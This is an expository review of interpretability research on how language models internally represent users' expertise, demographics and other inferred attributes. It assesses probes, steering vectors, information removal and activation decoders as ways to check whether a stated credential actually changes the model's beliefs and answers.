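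The score varied with these descriptions, but often didn't follow the usual stereotypes. White and Black users scored higher than Hispanic and Asian users in Gemma-2-2B, while Black, Hispanic and low-income users scored high in Gemma-2-9B. The reading level of the answers barely changed with race or gender, but high-income users got more complex answers in most professions. Income therefore seems to have affected the score and the complexity of the answers in opposite directions in Gemma-2-9B, which is hard to explain if the score largely determines that complexity.

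It is unclear how many of the differences are statistically significant. Fuentes and Mueller write in the introduction that changing only demographic information significantly changes the score, but they report no significant differences for gender or race in the caption of the main demographic figure. They conclude from the hiring task that the internal signals differ across demographic groups, but report in an appendix that neither hiring rates nor expertise scores differed significantly.

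A statistically significant difference in the score would also be easy to find. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always produce different activations, so "man" and "woman" will differ at least slightly along almost any direction. With 2,000 questions, even a tiny difference can be significant if it is consistent. Comparing "left-handed" with "right-handed" would show how much the score changes when the description has nothing to do with competence or social stereotypes.

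Reading level is a much noisier measure than the score, because the models sampled their answers at random and stopped after 100 tokens. A difference may therefore show up in the score but not in the reading level simply because the score is more precise. The hiring rates are also imprecise. Gemma-2-2B would hire 46.8% of candidates with Black women's names, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 56.1%. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12% once they made the hiring prompts more realistic, and intervals this wide may be too wide to rule out a gap of that size. Comparing the four versions of each résumé directly would detect smaller differences.

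With those reservations, the results suggest that a cue can change a model's internal score without visibly changing the measured behavior, and that things other than expertise can also change the score.

### What adding a vector can establish

Fuentes and Mueller say the expertise direction causally mediates the models' behavior. Their steering experiments show that moving the activation along e can change the answers, but not that a stated occupation normally changes them this way.

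Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate these claims with experiments that use only values the model reaches on ordinary prompts. Suppose prompt 1 ends with "I am a developer" and prompt 0 ends with "I am a carpenter", after the same software question. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be their expertise scores, and let Y(i, Z) be the reading level of the answer to prompt i when the researcher sets the score to Z. Averaged over many pairs,

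installation = [Y(0, Z₁) − Y(0, Z₀)] / [Y(1, Z₁) − Y(0, Z₀)]

removal = [Y(1, Z₁) − Y(1, Z₀)] / [Y(1, Z₁) − Y(0, Z₀)]

Each effect is a fraction of the natural difference between the two prompts. Installation gives the carpenter's prompt the developer's score to test sufficiency, which is how much of the difference that score can produce. Removal gives the developer's prompt the carpenter's score to test necessity, which is how much of the difference then disappears.

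For example, suppose the answers have reading levels of 9.0 for the developer and 8.0 for the carpenter. If replacing the carpenter's score with the developer's raises the carpenter's answer to 8.2, installation is 0.2. If replacing the developer's score with the carpenter's lowers the developer's answer to 8.9, removal is 0.1. The score would account for little of the effect of stating an occupation, even if steering at α = 5 could push the reading level to 11.

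Che and Li found a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B. A published sparse-autoencoder feature responds to names unfamiliar to the model, and strong steering along it raised how often the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When Che and Li set the feature to a high but natural value at the name itself, the rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, and the interval included zero. Setting it there to the value that the published steering reaches raised the rate by 12 points.

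Shih and colleagues found an even larger gap. Their effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in activation for Qwen and 26 times as long for Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, the effect fell from 54% to 0.7% of the reference for Qwen and from 82% to 1.7% for Llama.

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can also give different results at natural values. Che and Li computed a direction separating known from unknown names in two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, installing the direction accounted for 0.89 of the natural difference, while removing it accounted for only 0.07. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.27 for installing it and 0.61 for removing it. The Llama result could arise if other parts of the model carry the same information, so the behavior survives when one copy is removed.

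Subtracting the expertise vector pushes the activation far towards the novice side, so it adds a strong novice signal rather than only removing information about expertise. Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate fell from 49.6% to 24.8% under this subtraction. The fall shows that the push affects the model's decisions, but it doesn't show that the model was using the score before the subtraction.

### Removing information

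*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can read from its activations. The method trains a linear probe for the property, removes the directions the probe used from the activations, and repeats this with a new probe on what remains until no linear probe can do better than guessing the most common class. If the model then performs worse on its main task than it does with the same number of random directions removed, it probably used the property.

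They tested BERT, an older language model, on predicting words. Before any removal it was right about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
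| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

In a study by Elazar and colleagues, a probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common class, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal.

"Unused" here applies only to BERT's final layer, where the phrase boundaries were removed. The model may have used them earlier. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict, removing the boundaries from some middle layers slightly reduced accuracy. The best layer for reading a property can also differ from the layer where it matters. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a more precise removal method, found that the effect of removing part-of-speech information from BERT was concentrated in layer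 11, although linear probes read that information best in earlier layers.

A removal test should remove the property being tested and little else. Elazar and colleagues' method removed hundreds of directions for some properties from a model with 768-dimensional activations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found that, in two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. With methods that removed only one direction per class, removing detailed parts of speech lowered word accuracy to between 65% and 71%, while random removal left it near 94%. The original conclusion about parts of speech therefore held, though the effect was much smaller.

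The simplest way to remove an expertise direction is to replace h with h − (v·h)v, which sets the score to zero. In the pharmacist example, this moves the cardiologist prompt from (2, 4) to (−0.64, 0.48). But zero is below the novice average of 1.4, so the model would receive a prompt that looks more like a novice's than any in the example. Setting every prompt's score to the midpoint, 3.9, would remove the differences in score between users without making everyone look like an extreme novice. The cardiologist prompt would then move to (1.7, 3.6).

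In the hiring task, Gemma-2-2B's expertise scores averaged about 35, and accepted and rejected candidates differed by 0.23. Setting the scores to zero would move each activation about 150 times as far as that difference. A random direction would usually have an average score much closer to zero, so removing it would change the activations far less, making it a poor control.

### Information a model carries without using it

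Models can represent a property that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences about as well from these models as from models trained on mixed tenses, at 82.8% and 82.9% for one design.

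Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that Ravichander and colleagues used. When they started with random embeddings instead, tense probes reached only about 61% to 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In an artificial task that depended only on the first letter of two strings, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The task didn't require detecting this letter, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.

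These were small models with narrow tasks. A chatbot learns from a huge variety of text, and knowing who is writing often helps predict what comes next, so a representation of the user's expertise would be more useful to it. This doesn't show whether the chatbot uses that representation for a particular answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in Fuentes and Mueller's study. The features that best matched the probe's weights overlapped by about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features found only in the probe's group changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. An expertise score on the same model could likewise combine information that affects the answer with information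 that doesn't.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used tasks that associate demographic groups with names, professions and education levels. Removing selected features from Gemma-2-9B reduced its bias without making it worse at recognising demographic groups. A similar experiment could remove the expertise score and test whether the model's answers become less suited to the user even though it can still report the user's stated occupation.

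*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studied a response pattern it calls derailing by both adding and removing a direction in the model's activations. Adding the direction produced derailing. Removing it at all 80 layers cut derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, while removing a random direction left 19 of 50.

Removing the expertise direction at every layer was important because later layers can otherwise restore what an earlier edit took out. In Che and Li's experiment with a direction for refusing instructions, setting its score to zero at one token and one layer lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. Similarly, if a researcher removed the expertise score only at the full stop after "I am a developer" and the answers stayed the same, the model might still be using information about the user's expertise from other tokens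 or layers.

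## Probes trained on stated attributes, tested on real conversations

Fuentes and Mueller built their expertise direction from self-descriptions and tested it on stated occupations, but many users give neither. A pharmacist who asks about a drug interaction may reveal their expertise only by using the right terms, and a probe that recognises "I went to university" may miss a graduate whose education shows only in how they write. Most of the evidence on whether probes detect unstated attributes concerns age, gender, race and income, with a little on education.

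### From statements to stereotypes

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users state from what their interests suggest. Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations mix the two, because the chatbots that wrote them often conveyed an attribute through stereotypes. Neplenbroek and colleagues instead assembled 14,000 conversations from templates. The user opens either with a statement such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old" or with a greeting that reveals nothing about them. Over the next six rounds, the user asks for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. The item may be neutral, like bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, like miso soup for Asian users.

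The probes were trained only on opening messages, followed by Chen and colleagues' unfinished sentence about the user. They covered age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, each with an extra "no information" class. They reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers, but a short list of keywords could probably match that accuracy.

Conversations in which users did not state their attributes were a harder test. By the end of conversations about stereotypically Asian items, such as miso soup, the probe for Gemma-2-9B classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Probes trained only on stated attributes therefore responded to stereotypes too, though much more strongly in Gemma than in Llama. In both models, the age probe also drifted towards "child" during neutral conversations, an error unrelated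 to stereotypes.

Some users stated one group and then mentioned items associated with another. For several combinations of racial groups and genders, the probe on Gemma predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. Gemma also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often in its answers when users asked for advice or stories that depended on their background. Similarly, a cardiologist who writes like a beginner might lose the benefit of stating their credential.

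The probe's "Asian" class could still reflect a conversation about Asian food rather than the user's race. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses training data designed to guard against this kind of error. Each of its 2,500 prompts states the user's gender, race and class, and mentions someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that only detected the word "rich" would often be wrong. The paper's probes still reached an AUC above 0.98 in the three largest of the four models. An expertise probe could use the same design, with prompts like "I'm a student and my sister is a cardiologist".

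Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the probes to users who mentioned only a job. The class probe, trained on "I'm rich" and "I'm poor", tended to give higher scores when the job had a higher average hourly wage, with rank correlations of 0.70 in GPT-OSS-20B, 0.43 in Magistral-24B and 0.40 in Qwen3-14B. The gender probe's scores correlated more strongly with the share of women in each job, at 0.79 to 0.87.

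The association with wealth could come from the word "banker" itself, without any inference about the user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that older word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector, also carry associations with gender, race and class. Both studies also used short synthetic messages with one strong cue planted in each, and ordinary conversations seldom contain cues that clear.

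### How Belief Self-Distillation works

Real conversations rarely come with a label for what the model infers about the user. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov and colleagues get these labels from the model itself. Their method covers 13 attributes, including education (school or university) and the complexity of the user's reasoning (simple, moderate or sophisticated).

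The model first reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. Models can give a particular letter a higher probability regardless of which answer it labels, so each question comes in at least four layouts with varied wording and rotated options. Averaging the model's probabilities across layouts gives its elicited belief, b. For education, b might be (0.2, 0.8), meaning 20% for school and 80% for university.

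The next step uses two copies of the model, neither of which changes during training. One copy, the teacher, reads the conversation without any question. Its activation h at the last token has 4,096 numbers, which a trained matrix A compresses to a user vector of 128:

v = Ah

The other copy, the student, receives a question about the user but never sees the conversation. A second trained matrix, B, expands v to 4,096 numbers again, and the method adds the result to the student's own activation s:

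s′ = s + Bv

The student then answers the question with probabilities b̂. Training adjusts A and B to bring these close to b, by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ bᵢ ln(bᵢ / b̂ᵢ)

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. In the education example, a student that answers (0.5, 0.5) has D = 0.193. If adding Bv changes its answer to (0.25, 0.75), D falls to 0.007.

The student does not receive the conversation as input, so all its information about this particular user comes from v. Researchers can train a linear probe to read v. They can also change v and add the result to the model's activations.

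This design partly answers the concern that asking about a user makes the model infer something it otherwise wouldn't. The teacher's activation comes from before any question, so whatever v carries was already there when the conversation ended. But v may carry the topic of the conversation rather than a judgment about the user, and the student's remaining layers could then work out "university" from the topic. The user vector has 128 numbers, so it has room to carry the topic as well as the answers. The 13 attributes have 44 options in total, and since the probabilities for each attribute add up to 1, 31 numbers would be enough to specify every answer.

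### Transfer in each direction

Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on stated cues could detect beliefs the model formed in natural conversations, and the reverse. For the stated cues, they wrote four fixed sentences for each option, such as "I don't have much money", and placed them before 100 ordinary tasks. The natural conversations came from a pool of about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts, so the "natural" data includes a lot of text meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

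The performance measure is macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores with every class weighted equally. A class's F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct and R is the share of the class's true cases that the probe finds. The equal weighting matters for education because Llama-3.1-8B answered "university" for 94% of the conversations. A probe that always predicted "university" would be right 94% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.48, the average of 0.97 for university and 0 for school.

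These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the attributes:

| Probe trained on | Stated cues, macro-F1 | Stated cues, AUC | Natural conversations, macro-F1 | Natural conversations, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Elicited beliefs, full activation | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Elicited beliefs, 128-number vector | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Chance | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

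The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because the same four sentences for each option appear in both the training and test sets. Holmov and colleagues kept only the test tasks out of training, so the probe just had to detect sentences it had been trained on, placed in front of new tasks.

On natural conversations, the cue-trained probes' macro-F1 fell to 0.43, not far above chance. AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, also fell, from 1.00 to 0.66, so the directions themselves must transfer poorly. A badly placed cut-off could also account for part of the drop in macro-F1, since the natural beliefs were much more lopsided than the stated cues. Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B gave similar results, with macro-F1 of 0.39 and 0.40.

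Transfer in the other direction worked much better. Llama's belief-trained probes had an AUC of 0.92 on stated cues, the same as on natural conversations. The cue sentences moved the activations along directions that predict what the model would answer about its users, even though the probes were not trained on those sentences. This is better evidence that the model registers a stated attribute than a cue-trained probe can provide.

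The labels treated as correct for natural conversations are the model's own answers, so a score of 0.70 measures the probe's agreement with the elicited belief, which is what a manipulation check requires. It does not measure whether the belief is true.

These labels make the comparison somewhat unfair to the cue-trained probes. A cue-trained probe that correctly identified a user who left school at 16 would be marked wrong if Llama answered "university". The forced choice may also create beliefs, because the model has to pick school or university even if it had no belief before. Researchers can instead infer beliefs from a model's open-ended answers.

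An education probe may also transfer better or worse than the average over 13 attributes, since some of them, such as emotional state, have little in common with education. Only about 6% of conversations are on the "school" side, so the probe would have few examples of less educated users, and most of those would reflect whatever makes Llama depart from its usual answer.

Still, the poor average is consistent with the earlier successes. Miso soup and job titles are strongly associated with particular groups, and probes trained on stated attributes detect these associations. The probes transfer much less well when the cues are weaker and mixed with the rest of a conversation.

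### What else moves when a belief moves

To test writing, Holmov and colleagues computed the difference-in-means direction between the user vectors for two answers, such as "school" and "university". They scaled it to length 1 and added it to the activations through B at various strengths. This flipped 78% of Llama's multiple-choice answers about the targeted attribute. Directions computed from the raw activations flipped 21%, and random vectors of the same size flipped 13%. The corresponding figures were 51%, 38% and 27% for Qwen3, and 44%, 21% and 15% for OLMo-3.

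Reasoning complexity, the attribute closest to expertise, flipped every time in Llama but only 55% of the time in Qwen3 and 60% in OLMo-3.

The advantage over raw activations is partly due to training. B was trained specifically to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, while the raw directions were not, and the test counted changes in answers to the same kind of question. Some pushes were also large, with strengths tried on Llama ranging from 0.16 to 1.91 times the typical length of an activation. Holmov and colleagues give examples in which steering changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation, but the percentages don't measure how often ordinary answers change.

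When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama on one attribute of the user, its answers about the other 12 also flipped 37% of the time, or an average of four to five changed answers.

Suppose steering an assistant towards "expert" makes its answers more technical. If the steering also makes the model treat the user as older, richer and university-educated, any of these changes could have made the answers more technical. The experiment would show that changing these attributes together affects the answers, but attributing the effect to expertise would be a guess.

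Leakage has two possible sources. The direction may be imprecise and include parts of other attributes, or the attributes may be connected in the model, so that a user who seems more expert also seems more likely to have a degree. If they are connected, even a push along a precise direction would change several of the model's inferences about the user, just as "I am a cardiologist" should make a university education more likely. Comparing the push with a real credential cue would help tell the two sources apart. If the cue changes the inferred age and income much less than the push does, most of the leakage probably comes from the push.

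Researchers can also remove the overlap between two directions. Take an expertise direction e and an income direction i, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. A push of 10 along e raises the income score by 6. The adjusted direction

u = (e − 0.6i) / 0.8

also has length 1, but moving along it leaves the income score unchanged. It raises the expertise score by 0.8 per unit, so a push of 12.5 is needed to raise that score by 10. If the answers still become more technical, a change along i can't be the reason.

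In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. They found an internal signal that correlated with changes in the models' recommendations, by as much as 0.87. Removing the signal for one cue could suppress that cue's influence, but whether other cues kept their influence depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

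Yan and colleagues also found that signals from several cues largely combined inside the model, but the cues' effects on the output did not simply add up. An experimenter therefore can't measure the effect of income separately and subtract it from the effect of a credential.

### Real users and what they talk about

Researchers can check whether models are right about people by using conversations with users who report their own details. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets of such conversations. PRISM has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations from 1,220 people in India and the United States.

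Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model than those probed above, correctly classified PRISM users' education as low, middle or high 33.0% of the time with its reasoning mode turned off. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and always choosing the most common level would be right 59.7% of the time. Kimi did better at telling native from non-native English speakers, with 70.4% accuracy compared with 58.9% for always choosing the most common answer.

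Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did only a little better than simple baselines. The study kept all of each participant's conversations in either the training set or the test set. The best macro-F1 for any attribute was about 0.4 with all classes included and about 0.7 with two classes of equal size. For education in PRISM, the easier two-class test compared people who had at most finished secondary school with people who had a graduate or professional degree. Even with that contrast, the probes scored lower on education than on English proficiency, which had the best scores.

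Chen and colleagues' education probes did far better on role-played conversations than on real ones. A single real chat about the weather may contain almost no evidence of the user's education, so the gap doesn't show that models lack a representation of real users' education.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* also examined what affected the advice models gave after these conversations. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added the same questions about salary, health, law, politics and government benefits to each conversation, then tried to predict the answers from the user's details, the topic, the emotions expressed, readability and many other features. Topic was generally the best predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgeting or looking for a job.

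Gemma's salary recommendations show how little the user's group mattered by comparison. The table gives the average difference between the salaries recommended to two users:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $184 to the difference, while changing the group adds $3 to $14. Most of the difference is present even when the topic and group stay the same, so much of it depends on the particular conversation.

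Topic can also mislead a probe. In PRISM, people whose highest qualification was from secondary school talked more about animals and pets, and more educated people talked more about travel and relationships. A probe trained to predict real users' education could learn to associate talk about pets with less schooling. A classifier that sees only the words, like Garg's, could learn the same association, so probes should be compared with a words-only baseline on real conversations as much as on role-played ones.

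Topic is harder to control for when probing for expertise, because it is partly legitimate evidence. A question about troponin is more likely than most questions to come from a doctor. But a probe that only detects medical subjects would give the same score to a doctor and to a patient who had just read the word on a test result.

Researchers could use the Community Alignment Dataset to hold the topic roughly constant. In 19,981 of its conversations, the participant began with one of 560 set openings. Researchers could compare participants with different levels of education who started from the same opening, and test whether a probe can tell them apart by what they write next.

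### One kind of user, several cues

The choice of cue affects both the probe's score and the behavior an experiment finds. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, 2026) presented the same ten kinds of user to seven models through six cues. Four of the cues were names or explicit descriptions, each placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation). The other two were earlier chats, written either by people or by a language model.

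Explicit statements by the user led to significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute. Earlier chats written by real people did so in nine, and names in the system prompt did so in one. Another cue produced exactly the same significant differences as the real chats in only two of those nine cases. Yet the answers given under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation probably stays high, even when the cues lead to different conclusions about bias, because answers depend far more on the question than on the user.

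Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a sign that the user wants a personalised answer. Likewise, a model told "I am a pharmacist" might give a more technical answer because it takes the sentence as a request for one, regardless of what it has inferred about the user's knowledge.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models to infer the user's race from prompts with different cues, which amounts to a manipulation check. Llama-3.1-8B identified Black users as Black in 99.4% of prompts that stated their race, 14.5% of prompts in African American Vernacular English, and fewer than 2% of prompts that followed a real user's earlier conversation. If an experiment based on earlier conversations found no racial bias in Llama, the result would be weak evidence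 that the model is unbiased, because it almost never identified those users as Black when asked.

The race a model inferred also predicted its advice better than the race the cue was meant to convey. Inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of nine model-task combinations, usually with a much larger effect than cued race. This supports measuring what the model infers instead of assuming that the cue worked.

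OLMo-2, however, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet changing the dialect affected its advice more than any other model's. Tonneau and colleagues found that the prompt's readability predicted the advice in all nine combinations. Writing style can therefore change a model's answers even when the model, if asked, does not infer the group the style was meant to convey.

### Choosing a probe for a credential

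An experimenter who adds "I am a cardiologist" to half of the prompts can reasonably use a probe trained on stated attributes, because the prompts also state the user's expertise. For this experiment, it doesn't matter if the probe fails on natural conversations.

A second probe, trained on the model's elicited beliefs about the user's expertise, would be useful. If it were trained on ordinary conversations and its score still rose when the user claimed to be a cardiologist, a memorised job title would be unlikely to explain the rise. Probes for age, income and education would show whether the claim also changed the model's beliefs about those attributes.

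Probe results are harder to interpret when an experimenter conveys expertise through style instead of stating it. If a probe trained on stated expertise gives expert and novice phrasing the same score, the model may not represent the difference, or the probe may have failed to detect it, just as probes trained on cues failed to detect much of what Llama would answer about its users. This experiment needs a probe trained and tested on conversations in which experts and novices discuss the same topics without describing themselves.

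## Decoders trained to match what the model's answers assume about the user

If a user asks "Where can I renew my driver's license?" and a chatbot names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce call this a revealed belief, meaning an assumption about the user that shows in the model's answers to follow-up questions. Revealed beliefs come from the help that the model gives, whereas Holmov and colleagues got their belief labels from multiple-choice questions about the user. Choi and colleagues trained one language model to read revealed beliefs from the activations of another.

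### Measuring what an answer assumes

To measure a revealed belief, Choi and colleagues add a follow-up question to the conversation and sample several answers. GPT-4.1-mini then assigns a probability to each country, gender or other value that an answer might assume. It does this several times per answer, with the options in different orders, and the revealed belief is the average probability. If one of two answers gets a probability of 0.9 for Japan and the other gets 0.7, the revealed belief in Japan is 0.8.

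Some assumptions have nothing to do with the particular user. Llama-3.1's answers tend to assume that people live in the United States, so directions to an American licensing office aren't evidence that the model used information about the user. The researchers therefore also ask the model the same question without any information about the user and compare the two results.

The follow-up question can also bias the answer. When asked to write a third-person story about the user, Llama almost always made the main character a woman. Asking for an obituary or the summary box of a Wikipedia biography worked better for gender, at least in the 8-billion-parameter model. For other attributes in real conversations, and for the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers found no follow-up without a heavy bias.

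A follow-up question to test assumed expertise could be "What should I read about this drug?" If the model recommends prescribing guidelines, that would suggest it is treating the user as a professional, whereas a patient leaflet would suggest it is treating them as a layperson. The follow-up should be different from the deference question, because a manipulation check has to be separate from the main outcome.

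A revealed belief also doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer. A tourist who mentions the Eiffel Tower may get advice for residents of Paris because the model has inferred that they are French, or because "Eiffel Tower" makes the word "Paris" more likely. Choi and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They want to predict what the model will do, and they doubt that its "true" representation of a user is well defined.

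They judge a reading of the user model by two criteria:

- Consistency: the reading matches the model's revealed belief.
- Control: editing the activations to change the reading also changes the model's answers to match.

For example, if editing the activations changes the decoder's reading from "female" to "male", the model should start recommending different clothes for a wedding. Steering matters here, as it did for the expertise direction, because the decoder's readings could match the model's answers even if they come from information that the model carries but doesn't use.

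### How the decoder works

The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The researchers replace the activations at the question marks with activations from the original conversation, so the decoder receives the conversation only as activations. It learns to answer the question in words. Unlike a linear probe, which needs labelled examples for each attribute, a decoder can answer questions about attributes that were not in its training data.

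The training data covers 80 attributes. In each example, a system prompt describes the user, for instance as "someone who fits in exercise a few times each month", and the user then asks a question whose answer depends on that description, such as how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept an example only if the model's answer revealed the intended belief about the user. About a fifth of the examples passed for the 8B model (78,964 of 399,232) and about a quarter for the 70B model.

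The decoder receives activations only from the user's question. If it also received activations from the system prompt, those would largely contain the words "exercise a few times each month", and the decoder could learn to repeat them. The question about calories doesn't mention exercise, so any information about exercise at its tokens must have arrived through attention. That information could still be the words of the description rather than a judgment based on them.

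The filter creates a different problem for a manipulation check. It kept only examples in which the model's answer fitted the description, so the decoder was never trained on activations from cases where the description didn't affect the answer. A check on a credential has to detect those cases. The roughly 320,000 rejected examples for the 8B model would make a useful test. If the decoder still reported monthly exercise when the model's advice didn't reflect it, the decoder would be picking up the description rather than the model's belief about the user. Some of the rejected questions were probably just bad, so a researcher would need to select questions whose answers should clearly depend on the attribute.

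The filter can also accept system prompts that only reinforce the model's default assumption. It requires the intended value to be the most probable one and its probability to exceed the baseline by more than 0.01. A system prompt that raised the probability of "United States" from 0.90 to 0.92 would pass, although the model would have assumed the same country without it.

### True gender and assumed gender

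Choi and colleagues tested the 8B decoder on real conversations from PRISM. It identified users' true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It agreed with the model's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time. It also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on the true genders of PRISM users.

A probe trained on true labels can miss what the model assumes about a user, because training rewards the probe for correcting the model's mistakes. Suppose a model's assumptions about gender are right for 65 of 100 users. A probe that read those assumptions perfectly would also be right for 65. A second probe might use other clues in the activations to be right for 80, but it would be a worse manipulation check because it would disagree with the model about at least 15 users.

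The 73% comes only from conversations in which the obituary and the biography implied the same gender, and these are probably the ones in which the model's assumption is clearest. The figure also depends on how often Llama assumed each gender. If it treated 70% of these users as men, a decoder that always answered "male" would score 70%.

The probe and the decoder each had an advantage in this comparison. The decoder read the user's whole message, while the probe read only one layer at five formatting tokens just after it. But the probe trained on PRISM conversations, and the decoder trained only on synthetic ones.

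None of the tests on real users covered expertise. The PRISM attributes were gender, age group, region, employment status and marital status, and revealed beliefs were available for comparison only for gender. The closest test to one of expertise used synthetic self-descriptions to test for occupation, with 62 possible answers. Recognising an archaeologist from a stereotyped self-description is a different task from estimating how much a real user knows about archaeology.

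### A decoder that reads well but steers badly

To test whether they could control what Llama assumes about the user, Choi and colleagues used ten questions with answers that fit a new value of a user attribute, such as "Lebanon" for a user from Switzerland. They changed the activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers. Then they put the edited activations back into Llama and looked at what it wrote.

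Steering through a decoder that read all layers usually changed Llama's answers as intended. A decoder that read only the middle layer was about as accurate, but steering through it worked poorly for every attribute. Those edits changed the decoder's answers more than Llama's.

This can happen because the procedure searches for any edit that produces the desired decoder output, including edits to information that Llama doesn't use. Changing only the middle layer also leaves the earlier layers' keys and values unchanged, so Llama can still retrieve the original country from them at later tokens.

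Another experiment started by changing the model instead of the decoder's answer. The researchers found small groups of neurons that influenced which country Llama assumed the user was from, including 14 neurons for France. They strengthened the France neurons while Llama read messages such as one from a user who can't start the day without kimchi stew. Llama became more likely to give the user's country as France, and the decoders' readings, including those of the middle-layer decoder, also shifted toward France.

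The neuron experiment is more relevant to a manipulation check, because a check only requires reading the user model. A decoder could be useless for steering and still detect a change that affects the model's answers. To repeat the experiment for expertise, a researcher would first have to find neurons that make the answers more or less suitable for an expert, which nobody in this study attempted.

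### Asking the model directly

Asking the model takes much less work than training a decoder, and it often worked in these tests. Choi and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions in particular worked well with the 8B model, except on gender, which they suggest is a more controversial topic for a chatbot to comment on.

When asked for the user's gender on PRISM, the 70B model answered correctly 26% of the time when it could answer freely and 6% of the time with multiple choice. Guessing between "male" and "female" would be right about half the time, so ignorance alone can't explain the 6%. The model was probably avoiding both answers. The 70B decoder scored 47%, which is better than asking but no better than guessing, so this result is poor evidence that the decoder found a hidden belief.

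Asking indirectly doesn't necessarily help. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users and Know It* assigned a random six-character code to each age group and told the model to include the code for the user's group. The model still defaulted to "child". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone can't distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation, so even a correct answer could be a plausible reconstruction.

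A chatbot is probably more likely to estimate someone's knowledge of cardiology than to guess their gender, so asking it directly may work better for expertise than for gender. If the model refuses to answer or gives everyone the same estimate, the experimenter learns little about what it inferred about each user.

### Whose knowledge a decoder uses

A decoder is a language model trained on a great deal of text about the world, so it may infer an answer that the original model never did. If it detects "cardiologist" in the activations, it can use what it learned about cardiologists in its own training to answer that the user understands heart drugs.

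*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested decoders of the same type as Transluce's. On an existing benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses, a Llama decoder averaged 64%, the same as Llama reading the original text. With Ministral, the decoder scored 61%, while the model reading the text scored 68%. The benchmark therefore couldn't show that the decoders found anything in the activations beyond what was in the input.

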